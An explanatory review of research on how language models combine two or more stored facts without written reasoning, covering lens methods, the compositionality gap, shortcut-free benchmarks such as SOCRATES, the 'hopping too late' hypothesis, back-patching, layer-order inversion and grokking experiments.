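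For questions that the model got right, the researchers edited the hidden state at the city's name, replacing the state or country represented there with another. The answer changed to the new capital in 92% of 40 US pairs and 98% of non-US pairs. Random changes never had this effect. Dallas was therefore probably not a lucky example, although all the questions are about capitals and use the same wording.

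### Two ways of reading a hidden state

The same experiments suggest why the LLaMA-2 results for the second hop were so modest. Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from 2026. Before converting a hidden state into word scores, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by a correction matrix:

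lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l x_l))

The matrix J_l records how a small change at layer l affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. If J_l left every state unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

On the questions about US cities, the Jacobian lens typically showed the state among its top five words from layer 7 onwards, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. The entity recall score uses the logit lens, so it may register a bridge entity many layers after the model has identified it.

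The choice of lens also affects how well interventions work. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped states along the directions given by the logit lens, the answer changed in 38% of US pairs and 25% of the others, compared with 92% and 98% for the Jacobian lens. The nudge in the LLaMA-2 study followed the gradient of a logit-lens score, so it may have been a poor way to strengthen the bridge entity. This is uncertain because the two studies used different models and kinds of intervention.

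A word can be readable in a model's hidden states without affecting its answer. In Gemma-3-4B, "Texas" can be read both at "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Swapping one US state for another at the last word produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs. When "Texas" was swapped for "California" in the Dallas example, the model answered "California". Reading the hidden states alone would not have shown that the model used "Texas" in only one of the two places.

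The Anthropic study found intermediate results in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Midway through the sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the text the model was writing. When the researchers suppressed the kind of representation this lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

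Even a successful swap does not show which route a model takes when nobody interferes. For cities outside the United States, Zahedi and colleagues found that the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorised the link between city and capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer 98% of the time. The model could evidently get from a country to its capital, but it may not have needed to. *Layer-Order Inversion* found a similar pattern in GPT-J. At the end of the head entity's name, the answer became readable slightly before the bridge entity on average. In their second study, the DeepMind and UCL researchers tried to rule out shortcuts by choosing the questions more carefully.

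## Separating real composition from shortcuts

An ordinary accuracy score on two-hop questions doesn't separate real composition from shortcuts, or failures to combine facts from gaps in a model's knowledge. Researchers first found a way to exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, and later tried to exclude correct answers that could come from shortcuts.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models three questions at a time: a two-hop question and the two single-hop questions that it consists of. They kept the cases in which a model answered both single questions correctly and counted how often it still got the combined question wrong. They called this share the compositionality gap:

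gap = (both single facts right, combined question wrong) / (both single facts right)

If a model can recall both facts needed for 100 questions and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Questions for which it can't recall both facts don't count.

Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,700 questions that each combine two facts about a famous person. The facts were chosen to be easy to find separately but rarely asked about together. Most questions go through the person's country of birth. For example, a question might ask for the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born, which makes Mexico the bridge entity. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which reused the dataset, counts 14 question types about birthplaces, with 117 countries as bridge entities.

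Press and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-3 models knew the separate facts needed to answer a question, they still failed to combine them roughly 40% of the time. Larger models, up to 175 billion parameters, knew more single facts and answered more of the combined questions, but they failed to combine known facts about as often as smaller ones did. The models failed less often when they wrote down follow-up questions and answered them before giving a final answer, a method called self-ask.

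Later measurements still show the gap, but it shrinks as models get larger. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten solved examples and then a bare input, such as the name of a park, for which the correct output was the capital of the park's country. Across four such tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% to 49%. The improvement slowed with size, with none between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap also varied widely by task. Across 18 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed to combine the steps in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do each step.

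The measure can overstate the failure to combine facts, because a model may answer a question correctly once without being able to do so reliably. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered several paraphrases of the question. The paper tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about dates and the order of events. Without the paraphrase check, the failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual method would have counted.

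The gap can also understate how often a model fails to combine facts, because every correct answer to a combined question counts as a success, even if the model reached it through a shortcut.

### Two ways to skip the bridge entity

One question in the second study by the DeepMind and UCL researchers is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "United States" in at least two ways without retrieving 1984.

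A subject–object shortcut is a direct link between the head entity and the answer entity. For example, Johansson is an American actress, so a lot of text about her mentions the United States. A model that has learned this association can correctly answer a question about the Olympics without using any information about the Olympics.

A relation–object shortcut is a link between the wording of a question and a likely answer. For example, the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess for any question that ends by asking which country hosted them. A model that guesses this way would answer "the United States" when asked which country hosted the Games in a person's birth year, even if that person was born in 1988, when the Games were in Seoul.

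A subject–object shortcut depends on a particular pair of names, so researchers can look for texts that contain both. A relation–object shortcut doesn't depend on the head entity, so researchers can test whether the model still answers correctly when the question leaves out information needed to work out the answer.

Yang and colleagues applied the first check to Compositional Celebrities. For 85.3% of its 8,693 questions, the head entity and the answer entity occur together in at least one document of a single public training corpus. That leaves 1,278 questions without a known opportunity for a subject–object shortcut. (The paper gives this total as 1,728, but its rows add up to 1,278, which matches the percentage.) Questions about birthplaces seem particularly open to this shortcut. A long article about a French actor is likely to mention Paris, even if it never says that Paris is the capital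 of his birth country.

This is a serious objection to treating the 40% gap as a measure of how often GPT-3 fails to combine facts, because the model may have answered many of the remaining 60% from memory. But the objection doesn't prove that it did. Two names can occur thousands of words apart in a document without the model learning a link between them, and a model that has learned such a link may still combine the facts. A shortcut was available for 85.3% of the questions, but GPT-3 may have used one for far fewer.

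Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs that models use both routes. They applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and looked for the intermediate result in cases where the model answered correctly. When the task was to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't show up. In 82% of individual cases, the intermediate result was either prominent or almost absent.

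The direct route was more common in tasks where adding the same vector to each input's representation brings it close to the representation of its answer. Across tasks, this property accounted for about 65% of the variation in how visible the intermediate result was. That visibility was only weakly related to accuracy, so a model can do well on a task by either route. Because the logit lens can miss information, some of the "direct" cases may have involved a hidden intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with Patchscopes, which makes it less likely that missed steps explain the whole pattern.

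### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES (from "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a dataset meant to contain only questions that a model can't answer by a shortcut. It has 7,232 questions of 17 types, and each type joins two particular relations. The bridge entity is always a city, a country, a university or a year.

They started by choosing relations and facts whose first and last entities are unlikely to be mentioned together in writing. For example, many people write about where an actor was born or who won a prize in a given year, but hardly anyone has a reason to mention the actor and the prizewinner together. They also avoided head entities whose names reveal the bridge entity.

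Next, they searched about 4.8 billion documents from several public training corpora and dropped every question whose head and answer entities occurred together in any document. They included alternative names in the search, such as "the USA" for "the United States", because a document that uses them creates the same opportunity for a shortcut. For some questions they also checked Google Search. They used public corpora because the developers of GPT-4o and Claude don't publish their training data. Two names that never occur together in the 4.8 billion documents probably occur together rarely, if at all, in the text those models learned from.

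The remaining steps depend on the model under test. For each model, Yang and colleagues kept only the questions whose two single facts it knew. They then removed the questions it could answer by guessing, which deals with relation–object shortcuts. Among the questions left, they counted how many the model answered correctly without writing the intermediate result:

latent composability = (combined question right, no written steps) / (both single facts known, answer not guessable)

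If both measures used the same questions, latent composability would be 100% minus the compositionality gap, so a gap of 40% would correspond to a latent composability of 60%. The two sets of results are therefore roughly comparable, although they come from different models and questions.

### What 41 models could do

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, and even the best had low overall latent composability, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4% and GPT-4o at 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it combined the facts correctly in 92.8% of cases. Both GPT-4o scores count only questions for which it knew both facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

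The models scored about three times as high when the researchers left shortcuts in the data. An evaluation without the filter would therefore have credited them with far more latent reasoning than they showed on the filtered questions.

Latent composability depended much more on the type of bridge entity than on which of the best models was tested. The best models reached above 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. These results come from questions without a known shortcut, so the models could evidently combine facts inside the network in some cases.

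The overall scores say little about countries, because nearly all the questions go through a year. The paper's breakdown by type lists 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge entity, or 96% of the 7,232. Only 166 questions, about 2%, go through a country, and cities and universities share the other 91. Consider a model that scores 5% on years and 80% on countries. If it knew the facts for all the questions, these two types would give it an overall score of about

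0.964 × 5% + 0.023 × 80% ≈ 6.7%

The same model would score 42.5% on a dataset split evenly between year and country questions. The figures of 8.4% and 7.6% therefore mainly measure how often two models combined facts when the bridge entity was a year. They aren't good estimates of how often these models combine facts in general. The 42.5% wouldn't be either, because nobody knows what mix of bridge entities would be representative.

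The country result has the opposite weakness. It rests on at most 166 questions, and on fewer for any model that doesn't know all the facts or can guess some of the answers. This is enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, since even with 50 questions, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But most of the 166 questions ask about national anthems, and models may be good at going from countries to anthems without being equally good at other facts about countries. In the researchers' earlier LLaMA-2 study, a question type about anthems was also among the few with strong evidence for both hops.

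According to the abstract of the first version of *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), larger models tended to have higher latent composability, but the benefit of size differed considerably between types of bridge entity. Latent composability also rose roughly in line with the number of single facts a model knew. The differences between types may help reconcile the earlier results on the compositionality gap, since the measured effect of size depends on which kinds of question are included.

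All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answer many more two-hop questions without written steps, so the scores Yang and colleagues measured are not a fixed limit for language models.

### Why countries and not years?

Both kinds of question have the same form, and the models had learned the individual facts in both cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. Writers often connect facts through a country, for example by going from a person to a country and then to its language, capital or government. A model trained to predict such text gets practice in using a country as an intermediate result. Writers rarely use a person's year of birth to get to something else that happened that year.

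The researchers also looked for the bridge entity inside the models. They found that models represented it more often in question types with high latent composability. This suggests that the models were more likely to complete the first hop for countries, though it doesn't explain why.

OLMo is an open model whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Yang and colleagues tested these checkpoints and found that latent multi-hop reasoning emerged during pretraining, so it didn't depend on later training to follow instructions. Depth can't explain the change, because the network had the same number of layers at every checkpoint. The tests didn't identify which texts were responsible, however, so the finding is compatible with the explanation about countries but doesn't confirm it.

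A controlled experiment supports the general idea that exposure to combined facts matters. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, while for the others it contained only single facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people whose training text included combined facts.

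In the best version of the experiment, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of the exposed group, which it had not seen in fine-tuning. For people who had never appeared in combined facts, it got about 1% right, even though it correctly answered 82% of the single-fact questions about them. The model seems to have learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general procedure it could apply to anyone.

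If large models work in a similar way, they should score high on countries, because there are only a couple of hundred of them and each links facts in a vast number of texts. But the experiment used small models and artificial biographies, and the people in the unexposed group never appeared in combined facts as either bridge or head entities, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of exposure. The difference matters for SOCRATES, where a little-known person may never have appeared in a combined fact, while the country where that person was born has appeared in thousands.

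### Does the filter make the test too hard?

Removing every question whose head and answer entities occur together may also remove questions that a model would answer without a shortcut. Famous people and places appear in more documents, so their names are more likely to occur with any given answer. The filter would almost certainly remove the question about Scarlett Johansson, because many documents contain both her name and "United States". The remaining questions may be disproportionately about obscure people, about whom a model knows less.

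Yang and colleagues control for part of this problem by counting only questions whose single facts the model knows. But a model may know Johansson's birth year so well that 1984 comes up whenever her name does, and recall a minor politician's birth year only when asked directly. Latent composability rises with the number of facts a model knows, which fits this concern, although models that know more also tend to be larger. Yu and colleagues' corrections are only a rough guide to how much unstable knowledge might matter, since they tested smaller models on different questions. If a stricter check changed GPT-4o's result by 9.8 percentage points, the largest average correction they measured, its latent composability would still be below 20%.

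Models don't always do better when questions use better-known facts. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. When the questions were limited to facts that seemed more prominent, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

The filter may also remove cases of real composition. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born. The model answered some two-hop questions correctly when the two facts were in the same document, but did no better than chance when they were in separate documents, even though it could recall each fact. Adding unrelated information between two facts in the same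 document could lower its accuracy, but it stayed above chance.

Balesni and colleagues think a shared document may let the model learn to predict the answer entity directly from the head entity. That would be a subject–object shortcut, and it would be correct for the filter to exclude such cases. But a shared document could also make it easier for the model to use one fact as the input to the next. In that case, the filter discards the cases in which models are best at combining facts. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between questions.

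Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to country and year questions, and the best models still combined the facts in more than 80% of the country cases. This is the best reason to think that the filter doesn't produce low scores by itself. However, the filter does affect which questions are left. A person's name is much more likely to occur with the capital of their country than with the winner of a prize awarded in their birth year, so removing questions with possible shortcuts tends to leave a larger share of year questions. Models do worst on these, so the average score falls even if no model had used a shortcut.

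Some shortcuts may also have survived, because private training data may contain documents missing from the public corpora, and a pair of names may occur together under a spelling that the search didn't cover. Balesni and colleagues argue that filtering documents on the scale of a pretraining corpus is too difficult to allow strong conclusions about memorisation. Surviving shortcuts would make the models look better than they are, while removing familiar facts would make them look worse.

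How much these problems matter depends on what the score is for. Researchers testing whether a model can combine facts that no author has put together need to exclude pairs that occur together, even if this removes some good questions. If they instead want to estimate how often a model would correctly answer the two-hop questions people ask, they would need to keep many of those pairs, because people tend to ask about things that others have written about together.

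## Where in the network the second step fails

The SOCRATES scores measure how often models fail to combine two facts they have stored, but not where in the network the failure occurs. One explanation is that a model may identify the bridge entity correctly, but so late in the forward pass that the remaining layers can't look up the next fact. Biran and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called the problem "hopping too late".

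### Why the second lookup might come too late

The argument has four steps:

1. A model needs several layers to work out the bridge entity from its description in the question.
2. The model can't look up a fact about the bridge entity before identifying it, so the second lookup has to happen in later layers than the first.
3. Different layers store different facts, so the remaining layers may lack the fact that the second hop needs.
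4. Each layer runs once per forward pass, so the model can't go back to an earlier layer that has the fact.

Suppose a model stores the name of Stevie Wonder's mother in layers 4 to 8. Given the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the model can recognise him early enough for those layers to retrieve her name. Given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it may not identify the singer until layer 10. By then, layers 4 to 8 have already run on a representation of the song, so the model would fail on the combined question even though it answers each part correctly on its own.

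Most of the argument follows from how these networks work, but the claim about storage is open to doubt. *DiscoLoop* (2026) states that the second fact has to be available in the later layers, where the model retrieves the answer. Many facts may be available there, since Hochman and colleagues found that other, usually deeper layers can often take over the recall of a single fact. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reads earlier research as evidence that layers specialise only partly. The argument is more plausible if it claims only that the second step is less likely to succeed when the model identifies the bridge entity late, because fewer layers are left that might hold the next fact.

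### Looking for both hops in six models

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed the queries it could answer with part of the text missing. For instance, a model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" is probably just naming a popular person. More than 70,000 queries remained for every model.

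They then formed two groups of queries for each model. In the successes, the model answered both the two-hop query and the first hop correctly. In the failures, it answered both single hops correctly but got the combined query wrong. They sampled from each group to balance the types of bridge entity, which left 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model. The findings therefore rest on a few hundred queries per model rather than all 82,020.

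The researchers examined the last token of the head entity ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt ("is") in each query. Using Patchscopes, they took the state from every layer, inserted it into every layer of a second run and sampled three descriptions each time. If any description named the entity, they counted the state as containing it, and they recorded the earliest layer where this happened.

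The bridge entity was present at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of failures and 46% to 75% of successes, depending on the model. In many failures, the model had therefore probably completed the first hop. The table gives the average earliest layer for the bridge entity at the end of the head entity's name and for the answer entity at the last token.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge, successes | Bridge, failures | Answer, successes | Answer, failures |
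|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, as the sequential account predicts. In successes, the gap was 4 to 9 layers. The evidence that failures come from delay is weaker. The bridge entity appeared at least a layer later in failures than in successes in only three models, the two Llama 3 models and Pythia 12B. It appeared only 0.2 layers later in LLaMA-2 7B, and slightly earlier in LLaMA-2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

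Patchscopes also makes errors in both directions. When the model answered correctly, the method found that answer at the last token in only 71% to 86% of cases. It also found the right answer there in 33% to 65% of cases where the model answered incorrectly. Some of these may be chance matches, since the method gets about 3,000 tries per query on a 32-layer model (32 × 32 × 3). In others, the model may have recalled the right answer but then output a wrong one.

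The bridge entity's identity also has to pass from "Imagine" to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. Together, this test and two others detected relevant information moving between the positions in at least 71% of cases for every model and group.

In Llama 3 8B's successes, the transfer began at about layer 10, just after the bridge entity appeared. In its failures, the transfer began at about layer 7, but the bridge entity didn't appear until about layer 12, so the last position may have gathered information about the song before the model had identified the performer. However, the blocking test used a looser criterion for failures. Any change in the text counted, whereas in successes the model had to stop giving the right answer. That difference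 alone could make the transfer seem to start earlier in failures.

### Sending a late state through the early layers again

If a model fails because it identifies the bridge entity after the useful layers have run, then running those layers again should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the query and save the hidden state at one position in a later layer, for example layer 15.
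2. Run the model on the same query again, and replace the state at the same position in an earlier layer, for example layer 5, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the answer.

The saved state passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time. If the state at "Imagine" already represents John Lennon, those layers can now process it much as they would if the prompt had named him. Back-patching changes neither the weights nor the prompt, and the inserted state comes from the model's own run on the same query. A corrected answer therefore suggests that the model had the necessary facts, but that the layers needed for the second step ran too early.

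The researchers tried every pair of a later and an earlier layer, and counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair led to the right answer. This repaired between 32% (LLaMA-2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of failures at the end of the head entity's name, and between 36% and 62% at the last token. For the head entity, states saved from the lower layers, where the bridge entity forms, worked best. Inserting them into high layers didn't work, presumably because too few layers were left to finish the calculation.

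The best pair of layers was known only in hindsight. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With so many attempts, some wrong answers would become right by luck, especially if the answer is a common country or city. Biran and colleagues didn't compare back-patching with random changes to the hidden state, so it is unclear how many repairs were lucky. They say the method isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. The 66% figure is what a perfect choice of layers could have repaired in the most favourable model.

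Pythia 6.9B complicates the explanation. It had the highest repair rate, but its bridge entities appeared no later in failures than in successes. The claim about storage could still hold, because a bridge entity identified at the usual time may come too late for a fact stored only in the lowest layers. But back-patching also gives the model more layers of computation, so the experiment can't show whether the repairs came from access to facts in early layers or from the extra computation.

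### A test with pictures

Models that accept images allow a more direct test of the storage claim. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studies vision-language models, many of which consist of an existing language model with an image-processing component attached. Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, such a model has to recognise the glacier (the first hop) and recall that it is in Argentina (the second).

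The researchers discarded every image whose subject the model couldn't identify. They then compared each model's answers with those of a text-only counterpart that was given the subject's name instead. If a model had no separate counterpart, they used the same model with text input. Accuracy was lower with images in 11 of 14 cases. LLaVA-MORE-8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, answered 23% of the questions correctly from images, while its text-only counterpart answered 41% correctly.

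Venhoff and colleagues looked for the cause in three LLaVA models, all of which lost a lot of accuracy. When the text-only counterparts were given a name, their early feed-forward layers contributed strongly to recalling the fact, but those layers contributed little in the LLaVA models. Simple classifiers trained on the LLaVA models' hidden states could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle or later layers onwards. The same kind of classifier worked well throughout the network in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy.

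To test whether early recall was missing, the researchers took 100 questions per model that only the text-only version got right. They copied the outputs of that version's early feed-forward layers into the image version, at the position where they estimated this would help most. This fixed 35% of the failures on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random. The difference is good evidence that early layers hold at least some facts, and that a model that recognises an entity late misses them.

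They also tried back-patching with ranges of layers set in advance, rather than the best pair for each question, and repaired 13% of failures. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 32% to 66% for text queries, since the models and inputs differ, but it suggests that much of the benefit may depend on choosing the layers for each question afterwards.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

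The sequential account makes a sharper prediction for longer chains: each entity should appear in a later layer than the one it depends on. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this in January 2026 on MQuAKE, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions that records every intermediate fact. The tests used GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and applied Patchscopes as Biran and colleagues did. They included only questions for which a model answered both the whole question and each single fact correctly.

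A four-hop question of this kind could ask for the capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The chain runs from "Imagine" through John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan to Tokyo. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each kind of entity appeared in Llama 3 8B on the four-hop questions.

| Entity in the chain | At the end of the head entity's name | At the last token |
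|---|---|---|
| Head entity | 4.4 | 28.2 |
| First bridge entity | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Second bridge entity | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Third bridge entity | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Answer entity | 4.6 | 4.2 |

At the last token, the entities appeared in the reverse order of the chain. The answer appeared there at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity had appeared even at the head entity's name (layer 5.6). In the example, the model would have produced a trace of Tokyo before identifying John Lennon, so it can't have derived that trace by following the chain. The paper calls this pattern layer-order inversion.

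Among individual Llama 3 questions in which both the first bridge entity and the answer could be found, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. The paper's main text reports no inversion for two-hop questions, but this is true only of the averages, in which the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at 10.1.

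The inversion in the table does not occur in the averages for GPT-J's four-hop questions, where the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. On average, the first bridge entity also appeared slightly before the answer for three-hop questions in both models.

Noise may explain part of the effect in Llama 3. Patchscopes can generate nearly random text from early-layer states, and this text often mentions common countries and cities. The measure records the earliest layer with a match, so a chance match in layer 2 counts even if consistent matches start only at layer 10. To reduce this noise, the researchers discarded the 90% of descriptions that were least similar to the question. The gap between the answer and the first bridge entity in the four-hop questions then shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on how they applied the filter.

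Shortcuts are another possible explanation. Biran and colleagues removed queries that a model could answer without the head entity or the first relation. The MQuAKE analysis kept every question that met the test for correct answers, including any that the model could answer through a memorised link. One would expect an early answer in such cases. The inversions may therefore show only how models answer when they can skip the chain.

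### Recall and extraction over several hops

The paper's explanation extends Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall single facts, in which early layers recall many associations and later attention layers extract the relevant one. With several hops, the model recalls associations at many positions at once. At "Imagine", successive feed-forward layers may add John Lennon and then facts about him. At the end of the prompt, the model has read the whole question, and its early layers may make likely answers available directly. Later attention layers select among everything the model has recalled.

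The paper expresses this as a sum over possible routes to the answer:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(e2 | e1, r1) × … × P(answer | last bridge entity, last relation) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

P(chain) is the model's weight on working through the entities in order, and P(direct) is its weight on recalling the answer at once. The chain's contribution is a product of probabilities that shrinks as hops are added, while the direct route's contribution doesn't shrink this way. A correct answer may come mostly from one route or from a mixture. The paper doesn't estimate the two weights, so the formula describes the hypothesis rather than a measured result.

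A causal test examined whether early states at the end of the prompt matter:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the head entity's embedding, its vector before the first layer, and save the hidden states.
3. Repeat the normal run, replace one state with its noisy counterpart and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls.

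In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last tokens had a larger effect than replacing states at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing states at the last tokens had a much smaller effect than replacing them at the head entity.

These results don't fit the layer numbers well. Llama 3 is the model whose answers appeared unusually early in four-hop questions, but its early states at the last tokens had little influence. In GPT-J, those states had a lot of influence, but the four-hop averages showed no inversion. If the early answer were an important cause of the final one, the inversion and the influence should both be strongest in the same model. GPT-J also had only 42 four-hop questions that met the criteria, compared with 275 for Llama 3.

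The intervention also replaces an entire hidden state, not just any part that encodes the answer. The noise is added at the head entity, so it can reach the last tokens only through attention. An effect at those tokens shows that information about the head entity arrives early and affects the output, but that information could identify the song, the performer or the answer. The paper presents its interpretation of the early signal as a hypothesis.

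The recall-and-extract account instead holds that back-patching helps because a late state makes entities further along the chain easier to recall in early layers, without the model having to redo a particular hop. Both accounts predict that back-patching should sometimes work, so its success doesn't favour either. They differ more on failures. When a model knew each individual fact but answered the multi-step question wrong, Patchscopes detected the later entities less often in early layers, and the answer often didn't stand out in the final layers. The paper concludes that the model recalled or extracted too little, whereas the "too late" account attributes the failure to the order of events.

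### Do longer chains use deeper layers?

Another test of the sequential account measures how much of the network a question uses. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the calculations for later tokens. These layers seemed mostly to refine the prediction of the current token.

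They then computed a depth score for questions with different numbers of hops:

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the importance of layer l, so the score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If additional hops needed later layers, the score should rise with the number of hops, but on MQuAKE it didn't. This counts against the idea that models solve long chains by computing each successive hop deeper in the network. But if the second half of the network adds little new computation, a model has fewer useful layers than its size suggests and would run out of them more easily.

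The result comes from 20 questions per number of hops and averages over all tokens of the answer, so it could miss a modest effect. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result from questions with one-token answers. Each prompt contains a short family story and a question about how two people in it are related. For example, Michael has a son John, John has a sister Elizabeth, and the model has to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The chains have 2 to 10 hops. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Since the stories state all the facts, the experiment tests whether longer chains take more layers, but not whether later layers lack stored facts.

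The sequential account is better supported for two-hop questions. Bridge entities usually become readable before answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that swapping the bridge entity changed the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the same was true in Gemma-3-4B. The swaps are stronger evidence than this order, because a model may never use an answer that Patchscopes finds at layer 4.

No comparable series of swaps exists for three and four hops, so the evidence is mainly broad interventions and entities that can be read from the network. The MQuAKE counts show that longer chains are harder. On questions where it knew every individual fact, GPT-J failed 56% of the time with two hops, 73% with three and 81% with four. Llama 3 8B failed 41%, 59% and 59% of the time. Either a sequential process with limited layers or a small chance of error at every hop would explain the rise from two hops to three.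 Llama's unchanged rate at four hops could mean that it answers some long questions directly, although the three-hop and four-hop groups contain different questions.

Models trained on chains of facts behave more as the sequential account predicts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the probability of the answer rose only after layer 5, by which point the model had strong evidence for the bridge entity. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on chains of up to four hops looked up the bridge entities layer by layer. Language models can therefore learn to follow a chain in order, even if ordinary pretraining doesn't reliably teach them to.

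## What training must contain for models to combine facts

Whether a model learns to follow a chain of facts depends on what its training text contains, and outsiders can't inspect that text for models such as GPT-4o. Many researchers therefore train models on invented facts, so that they know exactly which facts the training included and in which combinations. Some train a small network from scratch, which can show that a certain kind of training example makes a model succeed or fail, but the network hasn't been trained on ordinary text. Others fine-tune a large model already trained on ordinary text, but the invented facts are then added late and in small numbers.

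### Training far beyond memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer network built like GPT-2 on random facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, and the training data contained all 40,000 of the resulting facts. It also contained two-hop questions with their answers, but these used only 95% of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own.

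After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered more than 99% of the training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of the 95% of facts had reached at most 9.2%, so it had mostly memorised the answers it was shown. When the researchers kept training it for roughly 50 times as long, accuracy on the new combinations rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is known as grokking.

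Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much each solution has to store. In one experiment, training contained 7.2 two-hop questions for each fact. A network that memorises everything must store 38,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A network that looks up both hops needs the 38,000 facts in its lower layers and at most a second copy in its upper layers, for a maximum of 76,000. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less.

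The experiments fit this explanation. The jump happened earlier with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop questions per single fact. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference.

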